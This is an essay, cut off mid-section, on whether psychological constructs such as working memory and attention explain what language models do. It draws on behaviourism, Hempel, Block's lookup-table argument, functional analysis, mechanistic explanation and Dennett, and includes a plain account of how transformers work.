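# Attention, memory and other psychological constructs as explanations of neural networks

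## Behaviourism, cognitive psychology and how a language model works

A psychological construct is a theoretical term, such as attention or memory, for something that nobody observes directly and that researchers use to explain behaviour. Psychologists introduced these terms to study people and other animals. Researchers now also apply them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting how a given text continues. They write that a model "attends" to a word, "remembers" a fact or has a limited working memory, which in people is the capacity to hold a little information in mind and use it during a task. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such statements explain what a model does. Much of their disagreement repeats an older one between behaviourists and the cognitive psychologists who succeeded them.

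A model might answer questions about a list of five names correctly, make a few mistakes with twenty names and make many with fifty. A researcher might then write that "the model fails because its working memory is full". If the researcher means only that errors rise with the length of the list, "full" is shorthand for that pattern, and the sentence does not explain the errors, since a pattern of errors does not cause itself.

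The researcher may instead mean that something inside the network holds the names, that it can hold only so many, and that the model makes errors once the list exceeds this limit. This is a claim about an inner cause, and it could be false even if every error count is right. The model might fail on long lists because its training text contained few of them, or because a longer list is more likely to contain similar names. Or the sentence may be a figure of speech, like saying that a computer has gone to sleep. In that case, the researcher is evoking a container filling up and would not defend the sentence as a description of the network.

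Error counts are enough to support the summary, but supporting the inner cause also requires a reason to prefer a limited store over the rival causes. The figure of speech needs no evidence, but it also doesn't explain anything.

### Three kinds of behaviourism

Behaviourism is the family of views that explain or define behaviour by stimuli, responses and history, without inner mental causes. It was most popular from about the 1920s until cognitive science took shape around 1960. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* entry separates this doctrine from a much weaker attitude, sometimes called by the same name, that any psychological hypothesis needs behavioural evidence. Hardly anyone rejects the weaker attitude. The doctrine has several versions, which have different implications for the sentence about the model.

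Methodological behaviourism is a rule about what psychologists should study. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, John B. Watson (1913) argued for it against the introspective psychology of his day, in which trained observers inspected their own experience and reported its elements. Watson complained that when an observer failed to reproduce a finding, psychologists blamed the observer's training, whereas a physicist would have checked the apparatus. He doubted that any psychologist could describe what "sensation" means in terms that three colleagues of different training would accept. Psychology, he wrote, "must discard all reference to consciousness" and look for laws that predict the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response. He did not need to deny that consciousness exists, because he argued that assuming its presence or absence in any animal would not change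 experiments on behaviour. A psychologist who follows Watson's rule would report how errors vary with the number of names without referring to working memory.

Logical behaviourism, also called analytical behaviourism, is a theory of what mental words mean. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle is its best-known defender, and Carl Hempel held a version early in his career. Hempel maintained that every meaningful psychological statement is "translatable into statements that do not involve psychological concepts". On this view, to say that a woman believes she has a dental appointment at two is to say how she tends to act, for instance that she sets off in time. Such translations ran into trouble because they relied on other mental words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, arriving at two shows a belief about the appointment only if the woman also wants to be on time.

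A further objection is that logical behaviourism cannot treat mental states as causes of behavioural tendencies. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers a man who often acts jealously. We would ordinarily suppose that he does so because he feels jealous, but if feeling jealous just is the tendency to act jealously, it cannot cause that tendency. Similarly, a logical behaviourist can accept "its working memory is full" as a description of how a language model would answer under various conditions, but cannot say that the model tends to answer that way because its working memory is full.

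B. F. Skinner's radical behaviourism is the version that critics most often get wrong. Skinner accepted that people have private thoughts and feelings. He counted these as behaviour that takes place under the skin and follows the same laws as behaviour others can see, but he denied that they have a special role in explaining the rest. He described a chain of three links, in which events in the environment have effects inside the organism, and these effects lead to behaviour. If each link follows lawfully from the one before, the behaviour follows lawfully from the environment, and information about the middle link "can in no way alter" that relation. He also suspected that explanations by inner states were circular. A follower of Skinner could grant that something happens inside a model when it receives fifty names, and still look for the explanation in the prompt and the training text.

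Edward Tolman and Clark Hull, two of the most influential behaviourists, objected to much of what Skinner wrote about inner states, and each used theoretical terms for what lies between stimulus and response. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, complains that introductory textbooks present only the most extreme positions and omit these "neobehaviourists". The omission matters here because psychologists worked out what a construct is by debating Tolman's and Hull's terms.

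### What cognitive psychologists added

Cognitive psychologists explain behaviour by processes that represent, store and transform information, and they took the digital computer as their model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) recounts that they found behaviourism insufficient and neuroscience premature, because a record of active neurons is of little help to someone who does not know what procedure the neurons carry out. They brought inner states back into psychology as steps in a procedure, which trained observers did not have to report.

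Textbooks usually trace the change to experiments on latent learning, which does not show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day, and by the twelfth its errors had dropped to about the level of the first group's. One rewarded run is too little training to explain such a drop, so the rats must have learned the layout during the ten days without food. If so, learning does not require reward, and two animals can behave alike while differing in what they know.

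The experiment is strong evidence against the view that rats learn each correct turn through food rewards, but weaker evidence for any particular inner state. A defender of reinforcement can reply that leaving the maze was itself a small reward, and that even the rats without food improved somewhat. A sudden drop in errors also does not show in what form a rat stores a layout.

Many cognitive scientists count Tolman as a founder of their field because he later wrote of a "cognitive map" in the rat. *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021) reports a former student's memory of a lecture in which Tolman insisted that important cognitive processes come between stimulus and response. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (2025) that Tolman nonetheless remained a behaviourist and used such terms as tools for prediction. In 1959, more than ten years after the paper on maps, Tolman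 still described the beliefs, expectancies and representations in his theory as "merely an aid to thinking".

Delmore also disputes the evidence for maps. In the "sun-burst" experiment of 1946, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then put them in an arena with many radiating paths, and some chose the one that led straight to where the food had been. Later writers inferred that these rats had stored the geometry of the room. But a lamp stood over the food's location in both phases, so a rat could find the right path by walking towards the light. *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that reading Tolman's early work as cognitive psychology is anachronistic, though his ambiguous wording invited it. Even an author's own use of a word may not settle whether the word refers to something in the animal or is a convenience of the theory.

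Critics of behaviourism drew a different argument from language. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) extended his account of learning from lever presses to speech, and in 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky published a hostile review. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, Chomsky pointed to how fast young children acquire words and how little of their speech anyone rewards. No child learns "house" by repeating it in front of a house to approving adults. By four or five, children understand and produce sentences they have never heard. Their abilities go far beyond their individual histories of reinforcement, so Chomsky concluded that they must have an abstract internal grammar, much of it innate.

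Handling endlessly many new sentences requires some inner structure that generalises, but that structure might be learned. Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models' success with grammar is evidence against the claim that no learner could extract syntax from data alone. Their success does not directly challenge the argument about children, because a model learns from orders of magnitude more words than any child hears.

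Cognitive psychology relies on behavioural evidence (data on inputs and outputs alone) as much as behaviourism does. Tolman counted rats' wrong turns in mazes and Chomsky pointed to what children say, and neither looked inside a brain. Testing a language model only with prompts and answers therefore does not make a researcher a behaviourist. The two schools disagree about what can be inferred from such evidence. Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability, and treat performance as fallible evidence of competence. Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to language models, noting that a model may succeed without the ability because the test items were in its training data, and may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

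### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noticed that psychologists used the label "intervening variable" for two sorts of theoretical term. They proposed to keep it for terms that only abbreviate a relation between observable quantities, and to use "hypothetical construct" for terms that also refer to some unobserved thing or process.

Their main example of an intervening variable is Hull's "habit strength". Hull wanted to predict the exact probability of each response on each trial, as *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024) describes, and he tied his terms to events that an experimenter could observe. He defined habit strength, H, by an equation:

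H = M (1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here N is the number of rewards so far, w is the amount of each reward, t is the delay before it comes, and t′ is the interval between the stimulus and the response. M is the upper limit on habit strength, and k, j, u and i are constants chosen to fit the curve to the data. Habit strength therefore grows with the number and size of rewards until it levels off, and it shrinks as t or t′ gets longer.

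Everything on the right-hand side of the equation is either a measurement or a fitted constant. If the equation predicts responses correctly, habit strength "exists" in the only sense at issue, and anyone who accepts the findings must also accept the term. The choice of term is a matter of convenience. MacCorquodale and Meehl calculated that the same four factors could form fifteen sets of intervening variables, all making the same predictions.

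MacCorquodale and Meehl took their example of a hypothetical construct from physics. A physicist who assumes that a gas consists of tiny particles obeying the laws of mechanics can derive, with a few simplifying assumptions, the law that pressure multiplied by volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. But nobody can deduce from measurements of pressure and volume that the particles exist, because the law could hold even if the particle theory were false. The particles have what they called "surplus meaning", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

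A term can change from an intervening variable to a hypothetical construct without notice. In Hull's equations, "inhibition" was a quantity computed from other quantities, but his accompanying text described an inhibitory substance that the bloodstream carries away. MacCorquodale and Meehl's harshest example is Freud's libido. A psychoanalyst may introduce it as a general name for sexual needs, then a few chapters later describe it as flowing, building up behind a dam and returning to earlier channels. The explanations now depend on these hydraulic properties, although the nervous system contains no pipes through which libido could flow. MacCorquodale and Meehl argued that explanations using hypothetical constructs should not "have to remain only metaphors".

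The distinction closely matches the readings of the sentence about working memory. Suppose a researcher defines a model's working-memory capacity as the longest list on which it answers 90% of questions correctly. This is an intervening variable, and the only objection to it would be that it is inconvenient. If the researcher then writes that the model fails at fifty names because the list exceeds its capacity, they are treating the definition as a cause without any new evidence. The causal claim may well be true, but it is about a hypothetical construct, and the error counts used to define the capacity cannot confirm it by themselves.

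MacCorquodale and Meehl asked that a hypothetical construct at least be compatible with the findings of the science one level below. A construct that looks like a bad metaphor may still prove sound if something at the lower level has the same formal properties, even if it looks nothing like what the theorist pictured. A "full" memory, for example, requires a part or process whose limits produce the errors, but it doesn't require anything like a container. In 1948 the science one level below was neurophysiology, which could explain little about complex behaviour. For a language model, the lower level is the network itself, and researchers with access to the weights can inspect every number in it.

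### How a transformer works

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The numbers that determine these calculations are called weights.

Before the network processes a text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network then assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. At this point the vector is the same wherever the token appears, so "bat" has the same numbers in a text about baseball as in one about caves.

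The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running sum at each position in the text the residual stream. If "baseball" came before "bat", the vector at "bat" may have lost its animal features and kept its sporting ones by the upper layers.

For this to happen, attention heads have to move information from one position to another. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the positions available to it and adds the result to the residual stream. In a model that generates text, the available positions are the current one and those before it. The network computes the weights anew for each text, so a head can draw on different words in different sentences. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head may give "class" a large weight when updating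 the vector at "it". Each layer has many heads that work in parallel and can specialise, some in subject-verb agreement and others in what a pronoun refers to. The rest of the layer, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the text is "To be or not to", most of the probability may go to "be". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A chatbot produces its whole reply by repeating these steps.

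The network's weights begin as random numbers. During training, the network predicts the next token in passages from an enormous collection of websites, books, articles and computer code, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers call this stage pretraining. The pretrained network continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on examples of good replies and on people's rankings of its answers.

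This procedure resembles learning as behaviourists described it. In *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, Gallistel (1998) lists among the assumptions of radical behaviourism that learning is one general-purpose process and that it changes the relation between stimuli and responses. He adds that many such ideas persist in connectionism, the tradition of research on neural networks. The resemblance does not show that a trained model contains only links between stimuli and responses. Millière and Buckner describe a closely related error, which they call the redescription fallacy, of arguing that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The training objective shaped the network, but knowing the objective does not establish what procedures the network now uses to meet it.

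The vision scientist David Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system has to cover the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical system that carries out the procedure. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers understand a language model's hardware, matrix multiplications and training objective, but still fail to predict many of its abilities from them. If working memory is a real cause of a model's errors, it is part of the procedure. Nobody wrote that procedure, so researchers have to reconstruct it from the model's behaviour and the numbers inside it.

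Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, so a conversation does not change them. Past events can then affect the next token only through the weights, which training has shaped, or through the context, which is all the tokens the network receives as input at that moment. The context includes the user's earlier messages and the model's replies so far, up to a maximum length.

This limits what "full" could mean. A recurrent neural network, an older design, processes a text word by word and keeps what it needs in a single vector of fixed size. When it reads a novel, it has to compress or overwrite the early chapters to make room for later ones, so "its memory is full" is close to a literal description. A transformer that receives fifty names still has all fifty in its context when it answers, and its attention heads can draw on all of them. If a limited store causes its errors, the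 limit must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how sharply the heads can pick out one name among fifty or in how much information the running vector at a single position can carry.

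## When a mental construct explains behaviour: the philosophical arguments

### Explanatory fictions

Skinner complained that psychologists infer an inner cause from a behaviour and then use that cause to explain the same behaviour. He called such causes explanatory fictions. One of his examples, in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), is the sentence "He drinks because he is thirsty". If "thirsty" means only that the man tends to drink, the sentence means that he drinks because he tends to drink. If the word refers to a state inside him, psychologists need some way to detect that state besides watching him drink.

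Skinner allowed that an inner explanation could be correct, but he worried that nobody would notice a wrong one. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he wrote that events inside a system are hard to observe, so theorists can "invent causes of this sort without fear of contradiction". He said in the same chapter that the mental process so easily turns out to have exactly the properties the explanation needs, and he took this as a sign that the process was fictional.

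Suppose a woman cannot recall a colleague's name, and a psychologist says her memory trace of it has decayed. She recalls the name the next day, and the psychologist says the trace has recovered. If she had recalled it only after hearing the first letter, the psychologist could have said the trace was intact but hard to reach. The psychologist gives the trace a new property to fit each result, so no result could have shown that there was no trace.

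Thirst need not be a fiction of this kind. An experimenter can count the hours since a rat last had water, or measure how salty its blood is, and use either to predict how much it will drink. The prediction could be wrong, so the explanation is no longer circular.

Skinner wanted more than independent evidence. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he wrote that even an observed inner cause does not explain behaviour "until it has itself been explained". This asks too much, because a burst pipe explains a flooded kitchen even if nobody yet knows why the pipe burst. The plumber needs evidence that it burst, but can look for the reason later.

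His other reason for leaving out inner states was that psychologists can always skip the middle link of his three-link chain, no matter how well they have measured it.

### The theoretician's dilemma

Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, generalised this reasoning into an argument against all theoretical terms, in physics as much as in psychology. He did not accept the argument, but he thought it deserved a careful answer. It runs as follows:

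1. If a theory's terms serve their purpose, they establish definite connections among observable events. A law could then connect those events directly, so the terms are unnecessary.
2. If the terms do not serve their purpose, they are certainly unnecessary.
3. The terms of any theory either serve their purpose or do not.
4. Therefore the terms of any theory are unnecessary.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means denying that useful theoretical terms are unnecessary. An example from elementary physics makes that claim look plausible. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" has exceptions, since some heavy woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. Physicists get a better law by using specific gravity, which is an object's weight divided by its volume. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. But we can replace "specific gravity"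 with "weight divided by volume" without changing the law.

Mental terms are harder to replace. Tolman and two colleagues once defined what it means for a rat to expect food at a certain place. Roughly, if the rat is hungry, has learned a path to the place and now finds that path blocked, it will run down another path that points straight there. Hempel, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, pointed out that standard logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its first part is false, so under this definition a rat that has never entered a maze would expect food there. Carnap proposed applying the test only to rats in the test situation. The definition then leaves open what other rats expect, so it gives only part of the term's meaning.

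A theorem by the logician William Craig seems to support the dilemma after all. Craig proved that almost any theory has a substitute that uses only the observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences. His method is to list all those consequences, remove some duplicates and make each remaining one an axiom. The list is infinite, and Hempel judged that scientists could not work with it. It also does not organise the facts, and no one could draw it up without first having the original theory.

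Hempel's main reply was that the substitute cannot do everything the original theory does. He imagined a small theory in which white phosphorus ignites at 30°C and has five observable signs: it smells like garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether. A chemist who finds all five signs in a lump will infer that it is probably white phosphorus and predict that it will ignite in air warmer than 30°C. This prediction does not follow by logic alone, because some other substance might share the five signs. Since the theory has no observational consequences that follow by logic alone, Craig's substitute for it contains only logical truths and gives the chemist no reason to expect the lump to ignite.

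Hempel concluded that the dilemma rests on the false premise that scientists want theories only for deducing one observation from another. They also use theories to draw probable inferences, organise many findings economically and think of new hypotheses. Lutz reports in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later found the general picture of theories behind this essay "misleading in several respects". The phosphorus example does not depend on all of that picture, only on a chemist being able to check the signs before knowing what the lump is.

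In 1959, Neal Miller gave an example of the same advantage in psychology. An experimenter can make a rat ready to drink by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. The experimenter can measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar to get water, or how much bitter quinine the water must contain before the rat refuses it. Connecting each of the three causes directly to each of the three measures takes nine laws. If every cause acts through thirst, six laws are enough, with three connecting the causes to thirst and three connecting thirst to the measures.

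The construct also makes a prediction that the nine separate laws do not. Suppose a day without water and a certain dose of salt make rats drink the same amount. If both act through a single state of thirst, they should also produce the same rate of bar pressing and the same tolerance for quinine. If they do not, psychologists have a reason to replace thirst with two or more states. A middle link shared by several causes and several effects restricts which combinations of results can occur, whereas the middle link in Skinner's chain, which had only one cause and one effect, adds nothing.

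Primatologists disagree in a similar way about chimpanzees. *Snipping or Editing?* compares two explanations of how a subordinate chimpanzee responds to a dominant one. In the first, the subordinate has beliefs only about what the dominant animal is doing, while in the second it uses these to form beliefs about what the dominant animal has in mind. The philosopher Elliott Sober suggests that the simpler explanation lets researchers drop a variable. As with thirst, the extra variable would be justified if it linked many different cues to many different responses, which a single cue and a single response could not show.

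Economy and new predictions are good reasons to keep a construct, but they do not show that it refers to something inside the animal. In *The Role of Theory in Behavior Analysis*, Staddon (2020), writing as a behaviourist, defends internal states that nobody can measure directly, arguing that they represent the data in as few terms as possible. He notes that one of Skinner's own statements comes close to this view. A behaviourist could therefore accept all six relations in Miller's example and treat thirst as an intervening variable.

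Theorists can also make a theory fit known findings too easily. Hempel described a mock theory of learning that combined the axioms of a non-Euclidean geometry with a rule that if the axioms hold, so do the known facts about learning. The theory implies all of those facts but would suggest no new experiments. A construct fitted to existing results may have the same weakness.

### Block's lookup table

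A behaviourist might treat inner states as useful tools and still hold that mental words are about behaviour. On this view, being intelligent means being able to behave in certain ways, whatever goes on inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against a version of this view that defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

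Familiar objections to behaviourism do little to weaken this definition of intelligence. One objection is that an actor can pretend to be in pain, so pain behaviour is not sufficient for pain. But it seems that anything able to pretend perfectly to be intelligent would have to be intelligent. Block responded by describing a machine that could behave exactly as if it were intelligent without being so.

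Imagine that an enormous team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. They might write that side's remarks as Block's Aunt Bertha would, to keep its personality consistent. They store the list in a machine. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them.

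This machine would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, so it is intelligent if intelligence is defined as responding sensibly. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance.

One objection is that Block has given the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He replied with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, going second against one and first against the other. The man copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are really playing each other. An onlooker may think the man is a genius until they learn his method. Block argued that we already treat good performance as a fallible sign of intelligence, and revise our opinion when we learn how somebody produced it.

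Block argued that certain kinds of processing, such as searching a list of ready-made replies, are not intelligent, but he did not say which kind intelligence requires. He allowed that something could be intelligent without working as people do. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their brains process information differently.

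The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. The size is easy to work out. Suppose a vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens and the table has one entry for every string of 20 tokens. Each of the 20 positions can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of entries is

50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 10^94

Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^14 entries. That table would cover only openings about one sentence long. For openings of 200 tokens, the number of entries rises to about 10^940. Most of these strings are gibberish, but a table that left them out would still be too large. Block took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences and arbitrarily assumed that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in 10^1500 ways.

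Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so it is wrong if an unintelligent thing could satisfy it, even if no such thing will ever exist. He added, less convincingly, that physics does not rule out infinitely divisible matter, in which a machine the size of a head might store any amount of text.

His main reply succeeds against the definition, but it does not apply when researchers use behaviour as evidence. A psychologist who tests a real system wants to know what that system probably does, so the size of the table matters a great deal. No real system can store a reply to every conversation. If a system responds sensibly to a wide range of remarks that nobody could have anticipated, it must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations, though its behaviour does not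 show which method.

A computer can easily store a table of all sums of two numbers below 100, which needs only 10,000 entries. The same table for numbers below ten billion would need 10^20 entries. A system that adds small numbers perfectly may therefore have memorised the answers, and an experimenter can test for this by giving it longer numbers. The system could also look up some answers and calculate others.

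### Functional analysis

If different processes can produce the same behaviour, explaining a capacity requires identifying which process produces it. Robert Cummins described one way to do this in *Functional Analysis* (1975). A researcher breaks the capacity into simpler capacities and shows how using them in a certain order amounts to using the original one.

One analysis of how a child adds 47 and 85 in her head might be that she goes through the columns from right to left. She recalls that 7 and 5 make 12, notes the 2 and holds a 1 to carry. Then she recalls that 4 and 8 make 12 and adds the 1 to get 13, so the answer is 132. This analysis breaks adding into recalling the sums of single digits, noting a digit, briefly holding a carried digit and moving to the next column.

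The analysis predicts mistakes. If the child forgets the carried 1 when adding 47 and 85, she will answer 122. Another child might round 47 up to 50, add 85 and take away the extra 3. If he forgets the last step, he will answer 135. Both children give the right answer when they complete every step, but their mistakes differ, and so do the sums they should find hard. A teacher who knows only that both children can add has no reason to expect these differences.

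Cummins held that such an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it, and when they combine in a more complex way. Saying that the child adds because she has an adding faculty fails this standard and is also an explanatory fiction in Skinner's sense. Holding a 1 in mind, which is the job of working memory in this procedure, is much simpler than adding, and psychologists can test it separately, for example by asking the child to remember a few letters while she does sums. If holding the letters and holding the carried digit draw on the same limited capacity, remembering the letters should disrupt sums with carrying more than sums without it.

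A functional analysis of addition can include the step of carrying the 1 without specifying the mechanism that performs it. In an old mechanical adding machine, a full turn of one wheel carries the 1 by pushing the next wheel forward a notch. In a child adding 47 and 85, some state of her brain has to do it. The same analysis may be correct for both. It would be wrong for a machine that looks up 47 + 85 in a table, because that machine gets the same answer without carrying.

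### The demand for real parts

Several philosophers of science hold that researchers have not fully explained a phenomenon until they have found the parts that produce it. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to an end condition. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, an electrical pulse reaches the end of the first cell, where small sacs release a chemical, which crosses a gap and binds to receptors on the next cell. To explain the signalling, a biologist has to name the parts, say what each does and show how they fit together.

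Predicting a system's behaviour accurately does not reveal how it works inside. *Gears vs Behavior* describes a contest to predict how a wheel turns when somebody turns a crank connected to it by a gearbox. The winning program predicts the wheel's motion very accurately but does not reveal what is in the gearbox, because two gearboxes with different gears may turn the wheel in the same way. A mechanic who wants to know what happens when a particular gear loses a tooth needs to know which gearbox it is.

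Craver's example is the set of equations, published by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley in 1952, that predict the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. The equations describe how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane as the voltage changes, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not know what let the ions through. In Craver's view, the equations alone did not explain why the membrane changes as it does. Biologists could explain this once they had identified ion channels, proteins that open and close with the voltage. Craver also warned that words such as "encode" and "process" often stand in for activities that nobody has identified yet.

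Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which describe what does produce it. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, illustrate the difference with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated housing. Schelling put two kinds of counters on a grid and moved them according to a mild preference, such as for a third of a counter's neighbours to be of its own kind. Segregated neighbourhoods formed. The model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, but it does not show what segregated any actual city. Likewise, the column method is only a possible explanation of a child's sums until there is evidence that the child uses it. *Making sense of transformer success* (2025) finds both functional and mechanistic explanations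 in research on language models.

In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that functional analyses are incomplete descriptions of mechanisms, which they called mechanism sketches. An analysis in which the child holds a carried 1 is false unless some part of the child, or some group of parts, holds it. They concluded that psychologists and neuroscientists offer the same kind of explanation. Both describe the same mechanisms, but psychologists leave out more detail about the parts.

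Daniel Weiskopf defended the opposite view in the same year. He argued that a cognitive model can be a good explanation as it stands, because it identifies causes of behaviour and predicts what would happen under different conditions. Its components need not correspond to anatomical parts of the brain. One psychological function may be spread over many regions, and one region may contribute to many functions. In that case, adding anatomical detail would produce a different model, with other components and for other questions, rather than complete the psychological one.

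Piccinini and Craver can reply that a part need not be compact. Cells scattered across the brain may count as one part if together they do one job. This reply removes much of the disagreement, but it somewhat weakens the demand for real parts. If any scattered collection of activity could count as a part, researchers would nearly always find one that fits their model. The demand constrains researchers only if they must show, by some test other than a good fit, that the collection works as a unit.

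The two sides still disagree about whether a psychological explanation is unfinished until someone finds what carries out its steps, but this seems less important than what they agree on. Weiskopf also holds that a cognitive model describes causes, so a model with a step for carrying is wrong about a child who has memorised the answer. Neither side would accept the model merely because it predicts her answers. They differ mainly about how much psychologists can establish with further behavioural tests, such as measuring mistakes and reaction times, before anyone examines what carries out the steps.

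### Dennett's patterns

Daniel Dennett doubted that a mental description has to match a separate inner part to be true. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he used the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of them are.

One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears after four steps one square further along the diagonal. No cell moves, and the rules are only about single cells. But someone who sees a glider on an otherwise empty grid can predict that it will be 100 squares further along after 400 steps, without working out what each cell does. If the grid has other live cells, the glider may run into them and the prediction can fail. Dennett regarded the glider as a real pattern, because a description of the grid in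 terms of gliders is far shorter than a list of every cell and still predicts most of what happens.

Dennett thought of beliefs in a similar way. If a woman believes that her train leaves at six, her colleagues can predict that she will leave the office in time to catch it, refuse a meeting at half past five and be annoyed if the lift breaks down. They can do this without knowing anything about her brain. He considered the success of such predictions reason enough to say that she has the belief, even if nothing in her head corresponds to that belief alone.

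On this view a construct can be more than a convenient label, since some descriptions capture a system's behaviour much better than others. But very different causes can produce the same pattern in behaviour. People talking to Block's machine could predict its replies well by asking what Aunt Bertha believes, so if the pattern were all that mattered, the machine would have her beliefs, even though it only searches a list.

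Dennett did not accept this consequence for intelligence. Block reports that Dennett raised the objection about size at a conference in 1978. Each further remark in a conversation multiplies the number of entries the machine has to search. Dennett proposed to count a system as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without this combinatorial explosion. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the new condition is about the processing inside the system. He also thought the condition was unclear. If a system only has to delay the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might pass. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail, since our methods may also work only on problems of limited size.

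The idea of patterns is most useful for constructs that describe the overall behaviour of a person or system. It gives less support to a claim such as "the model fails because its working memory is full". If "working memory" names only a pattern in the model's answers, researchers have no particular state to look for inside the network, and failing to find one would not count against the construct.

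### Five questions for a construct

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any construct. Independent measurement and successful new predictions are enough to support treating a construct as a useful intervening variable. Claiming that it is an inner cause also requires evidence about the state that carries it and about what happens when that state changes. Even with that evidence, it may be a mistake to call the state "memory" or "attention". Thirst in animals provides an example of good answers to these questions.

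1. Can researchers measure the construct independently of the behaviour it explains? Experimenters can set a rat's thirst by the hours since it last had water, and only afterwards record how much it drinks. Similarly, a researcher could measure a model's memory capacity on lists of names and use it to predict errors on a different task.

2. Does the construct predict something new? Thirst implies that two treatments with the same effect on drinking should also have the same effect on bar pressing. A prediction counts for more if rival explanations do not make it, and if the researcher states it before seeing the results.

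3. Is there an inner state that carries it? When an animal goes without water, its body fluids become saltier, and cells in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, respond to the change. For most psychological constructs nobody has found anything so definite. A state that merely rises and falls with the behaviour may also be a side effect of the real cause.

4. Does changing that state change the behaviour selectively? In the early 1950s the Swedish physiologist Bengt Andersson injected small amounts of salt solution into the hypothalamus of goats, and the goats began to drink. An injection that made them eat, walk and bleat more as well would have been poor evidence about thirst. Similarly, damage that ruins everything a system does cannot show that the damaged part was a memory store.

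5. Does the state play the role that psychology gives the term? Imagine a circuit that makes a goat lap at whatever is in front of it when its blood becomes salty. Researchers could measure its activity, predict lapping from it and switch it on and off. It would still not be thirst as psychologists use the word, because a thirsty animal also looks for water, works to get it, learns where to find it and stops when it has drunk enough.

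## What "attention" and "memory" mean in psychology and in transformers

Psychologists agree much less about attention and memory than about what thirst does in an animal, so a comparison between people and transformers has to start with what the two words mean in psychology.

### Attention in people

In 1890 William James wrote that "everyone knows what attention is". He described it as the mind taking possession of one of several possible objects or trains of thought, and neglecting others to handle that one well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science pairs this with Karl Groos's complaint in 1896 that the question "What is attention?" had no generally recognised answer.

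In 1953 Colin Cherry played people a different stream of words in each ear and asked them to repeat one stream aloud. They could do this but could say little about the other stream beyond features such as its pitch. Donald Broadbent proposed in 1958 that the auditory system can process only a limited amount of information, and that a filter blocks the unwanted stream before the listener works out what its words mean. A year later Neville Moray found that people could notice their own name in the stream they were ignoring, which a complete early block should prevent. Some psychologists therefore proposed that the filter acts later, after the brain has identified the words. Anne Treisman suggested instead that the filter weakens the unwanted stream without blocking it completely.

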